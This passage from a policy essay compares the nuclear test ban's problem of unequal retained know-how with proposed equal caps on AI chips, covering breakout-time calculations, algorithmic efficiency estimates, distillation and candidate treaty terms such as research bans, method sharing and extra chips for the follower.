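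Egypt's and Iran's reasons for not ratifying are less clear. Both signed the treaty but had wanted a wider ban during the talks, so they shared some of India's irritation. Neither has nuclear weapons to improve, which makes the missing data a weak reason not to ratify. Iran now has a stronger reason to avoid committing itself. Rudaw reports that the United States and Israel struck its nuclear facilities on 28 February 2026, beginning a six-week war. The war doesn't explain why Iran failed to ratify in the previous thirty years, but it has probably made ratification less likely.

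Doubts about verification are most prominent in the United States, and they are harder to resolve because the treaty is not in force. Until it is, parties cannot demand an on-site inspection, in which experts visit a suspicious location. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia in autumn 2026, but no party can yet demand one at Lop Nur. Senators can therefore cite unresolved suspicions as a reason not to ratify, while the lack of ratifications prevents inspections, the best means of resolving those suspicions.

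### Who would learn most from new tests?

In Washington, opponents of renewed testing rely on the same gap that India complained about. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, accepts that the ageing American arsenal is getting harder to maintain. But in a November 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, reproduced by Vandenbroeck, he writes that a return to testing "would likely benefit U.S. adversaries more than it would the United States".

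Many other specialists agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that American weapons scientists almost certainly understand the physics better than their Russian and Chinese counterparts, who could therefore gain more from new data. Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* quotes an expert who says that only Russia and, "to a much greater extent, China" would really learn more. The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?* cites Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies as saying that the imbalance in test data has annoyed officials in Beijing. If she is right, China resents the same inequality that India does, even though China signed the treaty.

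A rough calculation gives the same ranking. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, ten more tests would reduce it by about 0.5 per cent for the United States, 0.7 per cent for Russia and 10 per cent for China. By this measure, Russia would gain little more than the United States, and only China would gain much.

Floyd told Chernenko that one test by a major nuclear power would very probably lead other countries to resume testing or to test for the first time. The first-time testers would gain even more from each explosion than China would.

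Advocates of testing start from the premise that Russia and China are already testing. C. Paul Robinson, who directed Sandia, warned senators considering the treaty that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes him and adds that explosions of under 500 tons would reportedly let designers study how the fusion fuel in a boosted primary ignites and starts to burn, a step on which the whole weapon depends.

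Yeaw repeated Robinson's phrase in February 2026 and said it described the present situation. According to The Washington Times (2026), he argued that secret tests contribute directly to the nuclear forces that Russia and China are building for regional wars. The Heritage Foundation's *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons* calls for the United States to prepare for testing, but acknowledges that many expect China to gain far more if testing resumes.

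Another argument for testing does not depend on learning anything from it. In 2020, officials in Trump's first administration debated whether to resume explosions to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). The Stanford article argues that a test would not bring either country into talks and would let others close a gap that favours the United States.

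If Russia and China are cheating, Robinson was right that a state that follows the rules loses something. But American tests of the same size would not restore the balance, because stewardship already gives the United States better tools. An open American test would also make it easier for China to justify larger explosions, including the multi-kiloton tests it would probably need for unfamiliar strategic weapons. China might then gain much more than it does from small, secret tests.

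Mutual inspection would address the suspicion at less risk. Kimball recalls that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. This would make it much easier to tell ordinary activity at the known sites from cheating, though it would not rule out a secret test elsewhere.

### Why China signed with 45 tests

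China had conducted less than a twentieth as many nuclear tests as the United States, yet it signed the CTBT on the day it opened for signature. One reason is that it had finished the tests it most wanted. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that China announced during the talks that it needed more explosions before it could stop. After those tests, it could deter an attack with weapons it trusted, even if American designers knew far more than its own.

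The ban also restricted China's rivals by making it harder for the United States and Russia to develop unfamiliar weapons and by putting pressure on India, which China had insisted on including among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If China had refused to sign, it would have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states still claiming a right to test. Signing without ratifying let it avoid that isolation while it waited to see whether the US Senate would approve the treaty.

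Outsiders can only guess how Chinese leaders ranked these reasons, but their choice shows that a state can accept a permanent disadvantage in knowledge if it already has the weapons it needs. India did not have the weapons it needed in 1996, having carried out one explosion 22 years earlier.

China's needs may since have changed. Its arsenal is growing fast, and analysts have seen new drilling and construction at Lop Nur in satellite images. If China wants lighter or more specialised warheads, its small archive of test data matters more now than it did in 1996, though growth alone does not require new explosions. In February its foreign ministry urged the United States to renew the five states' commitment to the moratorium. A government that is better off without testing would do this, but so would one that tests in secret and wants the Americans to abstain.

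### Failure as law, success in practice

Unequal know-how is only a small part of the reason the treaty has not entered into force. It may have been enough to keep India out, and India's absence alone blocks the treaty. But even if India and Pakistan both ratified, seven other required states would still be missing. Requiring ratification by all 44 listed states did more to block the treaty than unequal know-how did. Under the rule that Australia and Indonesia suggested, 60 ratifications would have been enough, and the treaty would have entered into force for its parties by 2003 without India, China or the United States.

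The halt in testing has held up much better. India and Pakistan each stopped after a few days of tests in 1998, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. Their ten explosions fit the view that states with little data have more reason to test, though all three also had enemies to deter. Among the experienced states, unequal know-how has probably helped preserve the halt. The United States can maintain its weapons without explosions, and many of its experts want to keep China from catching up.

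That success is well established only for larger explosions. Floyd expects the monitoring network to become more sensitive, but told Chernenko that it will never detect yields close to zero. If the American allegations are true, Russia and China have both been testing below the network's detection limit. China's small archive of test data might help explain why it would cheat, but Russia has conducted 715 tests and would need a different reason.

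## How would retained know-how work under equal AI chip caps?

An equal chip cap, unlike the CTBT, would let both parties keep experimenting. The party that knew more would get a better model from the same chips, or the same model sooner. The size of that advantage would depend on what know-how each party kept, how quickly AI methods improved and how easily the other party could copy them.

### The four stocks in AI development

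| Stock | In nuclear weapons | In AI | Could a late starter build it up under an equal chip cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements of past explosions | Records of past training runs | Yes, for runs that fit below the cap |
| Codes | Warhead simulations | Training software and scaling laws | Mostly |
| Facilities | Lasers, X-ray machines, supercomputers | Data centres | Yes, up to the cap |
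| People | Weapons designers | AI researchers and engineers | Yes, by hiring and practice |

A developer's records contain the settings of each run, measurements of how the model improved, and notes on what failed. The notes on failures are valuable because a party that knows which ideas fail can skip those experiments. AI developers use most of their computing for experiments rather than final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. If two parties have the same number of chips, but one must use half of them to repeat work the other finished before the cap, that party has only half its chips left for training.

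A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how much a model will improve with more computing power. Like a warhead code, it is least reliable far outside the range of the results it is based on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer that has already done large runs knows which changes kept working at that scale.

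The value of these records depends on where the cap is set. The CTBT bars a newcomer from repeating even the smallest past nuclear test, but a chip cap would let a newcomer repeat any past training run that fits under the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. A newcomer could repeat both runs if an agreement also limited each run to 10²⁷ FLOP, but if the limit were 10²⁴, nobody could repeat either, and their records would be as hard to replace as measurements from a hydrogen bomb test.

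Under equal chip caps, facilities would be more equal than under the test ban, which lets a rich state build as many lasers and X-ray machines as it likes. Research talent would not be more equal. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. The best-funded companies can outbid others for them. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But AI researchers can change employers, and even countries, far more easily than weapons designers can, and they take their tacit knowledge with them.

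### Models that predate the cap

Developers would also keep the models they had already trained. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

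Trained AI models would outlast a chip cap, as stockpiled warheads outlast a test ban, but unlike warheads they can be copied at almost no cost and used to help develop their successors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an analysis of how governments could regulate AI through hardware, finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of a model's weights.

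Developers can use an old model as a "teacher" by training a smaller "student" model on its outputs, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, preserved 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing, Epoch AI reports. A party could use distillation to transfer part of the benefit of a huge pre-cap training run to a new model that complied with the cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limits on AI computing, would close this gap by counting the computing used to train the teacher towards the student's total.

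Distilling a model into a smaller one can lose some of its ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models, R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, while the largest of the smaller models scored 62.1 and the smallest 33.8. Distillation also makes an existing level of ability cheaper but does not, by itself, take a developer beyond it. A retained model is therefore more useful for catching up or cutting costs than for surpassing the best existing models.

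These models would favour the leader only if it kept them to itself. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If developers keep releasing open-weight models until the cap begins, a less experienced party could start with models only a few months behind the leader's.

### How efficiency shortens breakout time

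Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it decides to break an agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. Under a chip cap, much of that time would go on one forbidden training run. Its length is

*t* = *T* / (*N* × *s* × *u* × *e*)

*T* is the number of operations that a baseline method needs. *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the number of operations per second each can perform at full speed, and *u* is utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. *e* is relative algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given number of operations compared with the baseline. Multiplying the number of operations performed by *e* gives what researchers call effective compute.

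If *T* is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for Grok 4, a party with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 146 days for the run at baseline efficiency. A party that is twice as efficient with the same chips needs 73 days. Both figures assume that each chip achieves 40 per cent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a total of about 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

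An equal cap fixes *N*, or *N* × *s* if it limits total computing speed. It does not limit *u* or *e*, and retained know-how affects both. If less experienced engineers ran the same chips at only 30 per cent of top speed, the baseline run would take 195 days.

Because of these differences, equal chips would not give the two parties equal warning of each other's cheating. Suppose inspectors need 100 days to notice a forbidden run, agree on what they have seen and stop it. They would stop the baseline party's run 46 days before it finished, but the party with twice the efficiency would finish 27 days before they could stop it. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that detection comes too late to serve as a warning once a developer has trained and copied a model.

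Under a chip cap alone, the less efficient party can make up for its weaker methods by training for longer. If the agreement also limits each training run to 10²⁴ operations, longer training can't close the gap, and a party with twice the efficiency will have a better model until the other improves its methods.

### How quickly do AI methods improve?

Researchers usually measure progress as a factor *g*, which is how many times more efficient methods become each year. If *g* is 3, developers each year need a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability.

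The value of *g* is uncertain. Epoch AI lists published central estimates of 3, 6 and 16 to 20, mostly for the main phase of training, with uncertainty ranges that together run from about 1.1 to 300. The essay gives a best guess of 10 for all of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4.

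The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which separates the fall in computing needed to reach a given capability from the rise in capability achievable with a fixed amount of computing. The first matters most for breakout time, and the second for two parties competing below a cap.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. This leaves out better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress. At the high end is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The paper looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing so far.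 This measures how quickly the computing needed for a known ability falls, but not how quickly anyone could reach a new one.

Some of these studies ignore differences in software quality between developers. This matters for retained know-how because a chip cap would leave those differences in place. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that a paper by the same writer treated all developers as having equally good software at any given time, an assumption the essay calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that allowing for the differences could make the rate of growth as much as nine times slower.

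Past rates of algorithmic progress may also not continue once a cap stops computing from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good ones at ever larger scale, as MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains.

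If so, an equal chip cap would slow improvements in efficiency for both parties. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would slow that kind of progress much less.

### Turning a lag into a ratio

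If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year and the follower is *L* years behind, the leader is *g*^*L* times as efficient. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to an Epoch AI comparison that includes models up to December 2025. With a seven-month lag, the leader is 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as efficient when *g* is 3, and about 2.8 times when *g* is 6.

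| Growth per year (*g*) | Ratio, four-month lag | Ratio, seven-month lag | Ratio, 14-month lag | Leader's time for the 146-day run, seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 111 days |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 77 days |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 51 days |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 15 | 38 days |
| 60 | 3.9 | 11 | 119 | 13 days |

Later estimates of the lag vary. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, DW described China as only a few months behind. According to the State of AI Report, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had effectively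 closed.

These sources do not all measure the same gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that a model can match a rival at coding and still trail it elsewhere. Seven months is a reasonable middle value for the calculation, but a single number hides these differences.

The larger problem is that the ratios in the table are calculated as if the whole lag came from a difference in methods, when the two countries also have very different numbers of chips. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

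A rough correction would also count growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency also tripled each year, the leader's effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and a seven-month lag would mean a gap in effective compute of 15^0.583, or about 4.9 times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be using its chips about twice as efficiently as the leader. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year (*g* = 10), the gap would be about 9.8 times and the two would be almost equally efficient.

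This correction probably overstates the follower's efficiency. A company's total spending does not directly measure the size of its training runs, and two developers do not represent all of China. Followers also borrow from leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model, Claude, and a developer that depended on such borrowing might look less efficient without it. Even so, the table is more likely to overstate than understate the advantage that would remain once both parties had the same number of chips.

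Countries under an equal cap might not have the same number of chips. A cap is a maximum, so a country that could neither buy nor make enough chips to reach it would remain behind in hardware as well as experience.

### What happens to a lead under a cap?

If the lag is fixed and progress is steady, the ratio between the two parties' run times stays constant, but the difference in days shrinks. With *g* at 3 and a lag of seven months, the leader's breakout run would initially take 77 days and the follower's 146. Two years later, both parties would be nine times as efficient, and their runs would take about 9 and 16 days. The leader's head start would have fallen from ten weeks to one, but inspectors would have little chance of stopping either party.

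If the leader's research moves faster than the follower's, its lead in efficiency grows. Suppose the leader starts out 1.9 times as efficient, and its efficiency grows sixfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The ratio doubles every year, reaching 3.8 after one year and 7.6 after two. If the leader stopped improving at the start and the follower kept growing threefold a year, the follower would catch up in seven months.

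A nuclear test archive can keep its value for decades, but AI training methods go out of date quickly. What a developer knew when a cap began would therefore come to matter less than its ability to keep finding better methods. The inequality in know-how could be milder than under the CTBT if the follower's research were as fast as the leader's, or worse if it were slower.

Rising efficiency would also weaken the agreement itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a cap on training computing would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today and the agreement limits each run to 10²⁴. Once methods are 500 times as efficient, a developer can reach that capability within the limit. At constant growth this takes 5.7 years if *g* is 3, 3.5 years if it is 6 and 2.7 years if it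 is 10. The leader gets there first, ahead of the others by the length of its lead. The CTBT does not have this weakness, because better physics cannot make a banned explosion legal.

AI systems may take over much of the research, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Epoch AI describes a common way to model this, in which a party's efficiency grows in proportion to *R*^*r*, where *R* is the total research effort it has accumulated. Doubling that effort doubles efficiency if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

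Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that better efficiency lets a party do proportionally more research each year. The yearly growth in *R* is then proportional to *R*^*r*, and its percentage growth is proportional to *R*^(*r* − 1). When *r* is below 1, percentage growth slows as research accumulates, so the leader's relative lead shrinks. When *r* is above 1, percentage growth speeds up and the relative lead grows. The follower would still reach each milestone the same number of months after the leader, but that delay would mean an ever larger difference in ability.

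Estimates of *r* are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's author suspects that a shortage of computing power for training would hold back a runaway acceleration, and a chip cap would make that shortage worse. The cap would also limit how many AI researchers each party could run. But a leader with better AI researchers could still get more research out of the same number of chips.

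There are early signs that AI is speeding up software work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, added code that took very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. That is still a long way from AI doing all the research. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be widening because US companies use AI to develop their next models.

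### Chips make the product

A weapons designer uses a test to check whether a device works, whereas an AI developer uses chips to make the product. Writers on AI governance have therefore tended to compare computing with nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens AI training to uranium enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor or bomb fuel. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares computing with the fissile material inside a weapon, whose quantity affects the yield.

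An equal chip cap is therefore closer to an equal limit on plutonium than to a ban on tests. If two states had the same amount of plutonium and one needed only half as much for each warhead, it could build twice as many, but it would still need plutonium for each one. Simulation, by contrast, has replaced much of what test explosions used to do for existing warheads.

This difference should make the inequality milder. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This does not show that methods are unimportant, because when models differ by a factor of thousands in computing, the correlation can be that high even if some are twice as efficient as others. But Epoch AI concludes that better methods and copying probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the computing. If a cap removed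 a tenfold gap in chips and left a two- or threefold gap in efficiency, the follower would be much better off than without the agreement.

The CTBT offered India no comparable benefit. Under an equal chip cap, the country with the most hardware would give up the most, so it might object most strongly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its proposal.

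### How quickly do ideas spread?

Weapons laboratories classify most of their findings, whereas many AI developers publish theirs. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese AI laboratories release their code and weights. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Rivals can also reconstruct much of what a company keeps secret. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, several other developers followed with similar models within months. Just knowing that the approach worked may have helped them.

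This makes a lasting monopoly on know-how much less likely than in nuclear weapons, where countries have needed years to copy even a proven design. But knowledge also travels from followers to leaders, who read the same papers and hire from the same universities. Copying narrows the gap only if followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a developer that instantly understood a rival's method would still have to launch a new training run, which might take three months while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need to find out what works.

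Distillation has been the follower's best shortcut, and it takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a leader can restrict access to its best models. Alibaba has recently shown signs of releasing fewer models openly, and a government that feared a rival might press its companies to do the same. If that happened after a cap took effect, AI know-how would spread more slowly than it does now, and the leader's advantage would last longer.

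### What is an AI lead worth?

China could accept a lasting disadvantage in test data because a better warhead adds little once a state can deter an attack. A lead in AI may matter more. If it does, the state that is behind could find a small gap in how efficiently the two sides use their chips harder to accept than a large gap in test data.

Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no such basis if the winner gained a lasting monopoly. A government would be reluctant to give up a decisive advantage it expected to gain. If it feared being second, it would want to know whether its rival could get more out of the same chips. This is probably the strongest reason to think retained know-how could harm a chip agreement more than it harmed the test ban.

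But a lead in know-how is valuable only if the government that holds it can control what it builds. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would destroy its maker too. Two governments that believed this would have less reason to worry about which could build superintelligence first, because neither would want to. If they disagreed about the danger, the less worried one would still see the other's efficiency as a threat.

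AI is also useful for far more than weapons. A party with better methods could run more services for its businesses and armed forces on the same chips, whereas a better warhead does nothing for the rest of the economy. An article published by NIPP calls it a mistake to apply arms control's counting and capping to a general-purpose technology whose strategic importance lies in industrial competition. That competition makes unequal know-how a bigger problem, but it doesn't rule out every limit, since governments can count chips whatever people use them for.

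### Has anyone compared chip caps with the test ban?

No published study appears to apply the CTBT's problem of retained know-how directly to equal chip caps. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts at international control, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and power-plant safety, but the review does not mention a study of the test ban.

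Several authors come close to making this comparison. Daley uses the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, to show that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. He applies this to an agreement that would require governments to declare large training runs. His subject is verification, but he also notes that more efficient algorithms could let a permitted run produce what the limit was meant to prevent. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty cites the 1963 treaty in a note to its limits on training. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, mentions the CTBT as one of several arms agreements in difficulty.

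The closest parallel to India's complaint in Hatz's review is the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Hatz summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An equal chip cap would lock in much less than the Baruch Plan, because the follower could keep training models and improving its methods.

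## What treaty terms could reduce a retained advantage in AI?

If negotiators feared that an equal chip cap would preserve one country's lead, they could add terms to narrow it. They could restrict research, require the leader to share its methods, allow the other party more chips, limit what AI models can do, or set a date for renegotiation. The detailed proposals come from researchers, and as of December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have proposed an equal chip cap or any of these terms to go with one.

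### Restricting research as well as chips

The CTBT banned nuclear explosions but left simulation, their substitute, legal. An AI agreement could also restrict the substitute for more chips, which is research into getting more from the same ones. MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does this. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, about 1/660 of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

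Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much cheaper, improve AI chips or let developers train models outside monitored data centres. A technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but work on specialised uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

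The approved list would reduce the leader's advantage more directly than anything in the CTBT. A developer would have to disclose a secret method and get it approved before using it in a sizeable run. Developers would also have to show inspectors their code and training data, and the technical body would pass what it learned to both governments. The draft has rules against copying, but the less experienced side would probably still learn a good deal.

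But the research ban would also stop the follower from catching up. Existing models would stay in use, partly because many have public weights that nobody could recall. A leader that had completed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement would keep a model trained with 500 times the computing a newcomer could lawfully use. A weapons laboratory that stopped its research would lose skills as people retired, but a stored model does not deteriorate, so this part of the AI gap could last as long as the agreement.

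Indonesia's attempt to ban simulation failed partly because nobody could have verified compliance. It is unclear whether AI research would be easier to check than laboratory weapons work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, from whistleblowers to automated code review, but is unsure how well they would work.

Early experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, and MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring, whereas a subcritical experiment needs plutonium and a specialised site. No instrument can identify a prohibited idea, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a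 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

The large experiments that show which ideas work at scale are easier to detect than the original discoveries. Inspectors could miss a discovery and still notice when someone tried to use it in a large declared data centre. The test ban gave inspectors no similar opportunity with simulation, because a weapons laboratory can write, run and use the code entirely inside its own secret buildings.

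Inspectors could also monitor AI researchers. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. The monitoring might be manageable, since Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. The draft cites an encouraging precedent, a centre established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

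Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of what it was. As a rough illustration, suppose that efficiency now triples each year and that its growth rate fell to a tenth. Efficiency would then improve by about 12 per cent a year. The 500-fold gain needed to bring a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within the 10²⁴ limit would take 57 years instead of just under six.

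That calculation assumes that people do the research. AI systems that could do it themselves would be easy to copy and hard to detect, and a government would need only a hidden data centre to run them. A research ban looks easier to verify than a ban on simulation would have been, but only while progress depends on people and large clusters.

Restricting research would also have greater drawbacks, because governments would gain wide powers over what scientists may study and everyone would give up some useful advances. The draft says that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but it identifies no other way to stop better methods from undoing the limit on computing.

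### Sharing the leader's methods

Negotiators could instead require the leader to share what it knows, so that both parties get the same results from each chip. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project, comes close to this. Also called Plan A, it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side's research is open to the other. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

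Nuclear-armed states have shared weapons know-how, but mostly with allies. The United States reportedly considered offering China simulation technology if it stopped testing, so a government may see reason to help a rival that accepts limits. A treaty duty to share everything would go much further. Sharing should be easier in AI than in weapons design, because working code is a large part of the method and runs on anyone's chips. The recipient would still need experienced people to judge which new ideas were worth a large training run.

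The main objection is that sharing methods would also make cheating faster. In the earlier example, inspectors who needed 100 days could stop the follower's 146-day run but not the leader's 73-day run. If the leader shared its methods, both runs would take 73 days and the inspectors could stop neither.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model. In the model, a follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

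These figures come from an invented scenario, with assumed values for what each country stands to gain. But the reasoning applies to an equal chip cap, which could by itself give the follower as much computing as the leader and so leave inspectors less time to work. Giving the follower the leader's methods as well would make the agreement fairer, but would shorten that time further.

Supporters of Plan A argue that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing. But if they stop during a pause, even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

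Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives a different reason for openness: people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But published methods may reach countries and groups outside the agreement. Scher's list of ways to support a research ban includes the opposite policy, keeping today's algorithms and data secret.

A compromise would be to share only the methods on the approved list, with working code. Both parties could then use their chips equally well in permitted training, and the leader could keep its other methods secret. The leader would still have an advantage if it broke the agreement, so this compromise would address the complaint about fairness better than the fear of a breakout.

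### Giving the less efficient party more chips

If the leader gets twice as much effective compute from each chip, negotiators could allow the follower twice as many chips. Suppose the leader may have 100,000 H100s and the follower 200,000. The table uses the same forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as before, and measures effective compute as the number of chips that would be needed to match it using the follower's original methods.

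| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Effective compute at the start | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Forbidden run at the start | 73 days | 73 days |
| Effective compute once the follower has the leader's method | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Forbidden run once the follower has the leader's method | 73 days | 37 days |

Once the method leaks, the compensated follower has twice the leader's effective compute. This could happen without cheating, for example if an engineer changes jobs or the leader publishes a paper. Negotiators could compromise by giving the follower about 141,000 chips. The follower would then have 0.7 times the leader's effective compute before a leak and 1.4 times after it. Both imbalances are smaller than twofold, but one side would always have grounds for complaint.

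The two sides would also struggle to agree on the size of the gap. For a seven-month lag, published estimates of how fast AI methods improve imply that the leader is from 1.3 to 11 times as efficient as the follower. Both sides would have a reason to look less efficient than they are. The follower would want more chips, and the leader would want to keep its rival from getting them. The leader could best prove its efficiency by revealing its methods, but that would close the gap that the extra chips were meant to offset.

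Countries' needs also differed in the test-ban talks, where France wanted a far higher limit than the United States did. The negotiators settled on a limit of zero for everyone, and France and China in effect made up for this by testing until shortly before the treaty opened for signature.

Some arms treaties set unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan eventually gave notice to terminate it, as Finke notes in a July 2026 paper surveying how such agreements end. Allowing extra chips would favour the weaker party instead, but the inequality would be just as visible. An American president would have to ask the Senate to approve a treaty that, on paper, allowed China twice as much computing hardware as the United States.

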